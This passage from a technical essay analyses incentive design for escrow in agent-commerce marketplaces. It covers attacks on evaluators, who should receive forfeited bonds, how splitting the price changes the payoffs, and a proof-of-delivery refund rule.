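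#### Four attacks on evaluators

The survey of agent commerce by Mao and colleagues lists collusion of this kind with three other attacks.

- *Bribery*: the worker pays the evaluator to approve bad work. A client could equally pay it to say nothing, which is harder to prove.
- *Fake identities*: one person registers many evaluators to improve the odds of selection. A required deposit makes each of them cost money, but if selection depends on the size of the deposit, splitting it among many identities brings no advantage in the first place.
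- *Substitution*: the attacker sees a pending transaction that would appoint an evaluator and gets its own evaluator appointed first.

They recommend four defences: bonds that evaluators lose for misconduct, committees chosen by a draw that nobody can predict or alter, secure hardware that attests to evaluators' independence, and monitoring for unusual patterns of approval. They regard collusion to drain an escrow as one of the more speculative attacks in their survey. The direct evidence they cite comes from two protocols' documents, not a known theft, so nobody can yet say how common such collusion is.

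A committee in which two of three evaluators must agree also makes silence more expensive to buy. If each evaluator independently misses 2 percent of its deadlines, two or more are silent in only about 0.12 percent of jobs. A client that wants a free job has to silence two of them, and if each would lose a 1,000-dollar bond, the client has to compensate them for 2,000 dollars in losses to gain 1,000. But the client must pay three evaluators, and the protection disappears if all three run on the same server or belong to the same person.

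Monitoring should cover missed deadlines as well as approvals. If failures were independent, an evaluator that normally misses 2 percent of deadlines would miss five or more in a set of 20 jobs for the same client in only about one of every 26,000 such sets. One long outage could also cause that many misses, so a marketplace should check whether the evaluator missed other clients' deadlines at the same time.

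### Who should get a forfeited bond

The victim has the strongest claim to a bond, but paying the victim gives them a reason to cause the failure. Three ways of handling the money weaken that incentive, and each has a drawback.

If the worker's 500-dollar bond is destroyed instead of paid to someone, a client that knocks the worker offline gets only its refund and gives up the 400 dollars it would have gained from the job. The worker still has the same reason to deliver, and an evaluator that stays silent to help a client still loses its own bond. But the victim of a real disappearance gets nothing, so a worker that did good work but had a silent evaluator is still out 600 dollars. Destroying the bond also doesn't stop a competitor from attacking the worker to ruin it, or a blackmailer from demanding 200 dollars to leave it alone.

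The money could go to a third party, such as a shared fund that compensates victims, but whoever controls the fund then gains from failures. Suppose a marketplace keeps the bonds and also sets the deadlines. If it shortens the deadlines so that evaluators miss 3 percent of them instead of 2 percent, it collects ten more 1,000-dollar bonds for every 1,000 jobs.

The same happens if the money goes to whoever reports a failure. MakerDAO pays people who trigger or restart an auction, and warns that if the reward is too high, someone could create many risky loans just to liquidate them. It advises keeping the reward below the penalty the borrower pays, which protects the system's finances but doesn't always make the scheme unprofitable. It would be safer to send a forfeited bond to a fund that neither the reporter nor the marketplace controls, and to pay the reporter a small fixed reward.

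**Paying the victim only part of the forfeited money.** The client could receive 300 of the worker's 500 dollars, with the rest destroyed. The client then gains 300 dollars from a failure and 400 from a finished job, while the worker still stands to lose 500. In general, the victim should receive less than it would have gained from a finished job. However, the contract has no access to that figure. A client that has lost interest in the job, perhaps because its meeting was cancelled, gains nothing from delivery, so even a small share gives it a reason to hope for a crash.

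#### Splitting the price

A contract could also split the price between the worker and the client when the evaluator stays silent, so that neither bears the whole loss. The table shows the result when the worker gets different shares of the 1,000 dollars and the client gets the rest back.

| Payment to worker | Good work: client | Good work: worker | Empty file: worker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $0 | +$1,400 | −$600 | $0 |
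| $400 | +$1,000 | −$200 | +$400 |
| $600 | +$800 | $0 | +$600 |
| $1,000 | +$400 | +$400 | +$1,000 |

No way of splitting the money removes both the worker's temptation to cheat and the client's temptation to silence the evaluator. A worker that can count on the evaluator's silence earns more by submitting an empty file than by doing honest work if it receives more than 400 dollars when the evaluator is silent. The client gains from that silence unless the worker receives the full 1,000. A payment of 600 dollars covers an honest worker's costs, but the client still saves 400 dollars by keeping the evaluator quiet. Splitting therefore suits accidental failures better than deliberate ones.

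#### Changing the default after proof of delivery

Alternatively, the contract can refund the client if the deadline passes without proof of delivery, and pay the worker if there is proof. A client that has the work then gains the usual 400 dollars whether or not the evaluator responds, so it has no reason to silence the evaluator. A worker that sends an empty file has no proof and gets nothing. This removes the profit in the first two rows of the opening table without requiring a bond.

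This rule works only if the proof tests the work itself. If a hash or the worker's own signature were enough, a worker could again be paid for an empty file. The rule is strong when a program can check the result, as in tests by Sun and colleagues, where every correct output was paid despite a silent operator. For a design or a legal memo, someone still has to judge quality, and whoever does so becomes the new target for bribes and attacks.

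If the client can read the file before the proof is on record, it can take the work and then try to block the proof. The worker should therefore send the file encrypted and release the key only after the contract has accepted the proof. This requires a checking program that can test the file without revealing it.

A client with access to the file could still flood the network in the last few minutes before the deadline, as someone may have done at MakerDAO, so that the proof arrives late and the refund goes through. A worker can avoid this by submitting hours early. The contract could also extend the deadline while fees are far above normal, but it would need to limit extensions, or anyone willing to drive up fees could keep the client's money locked.
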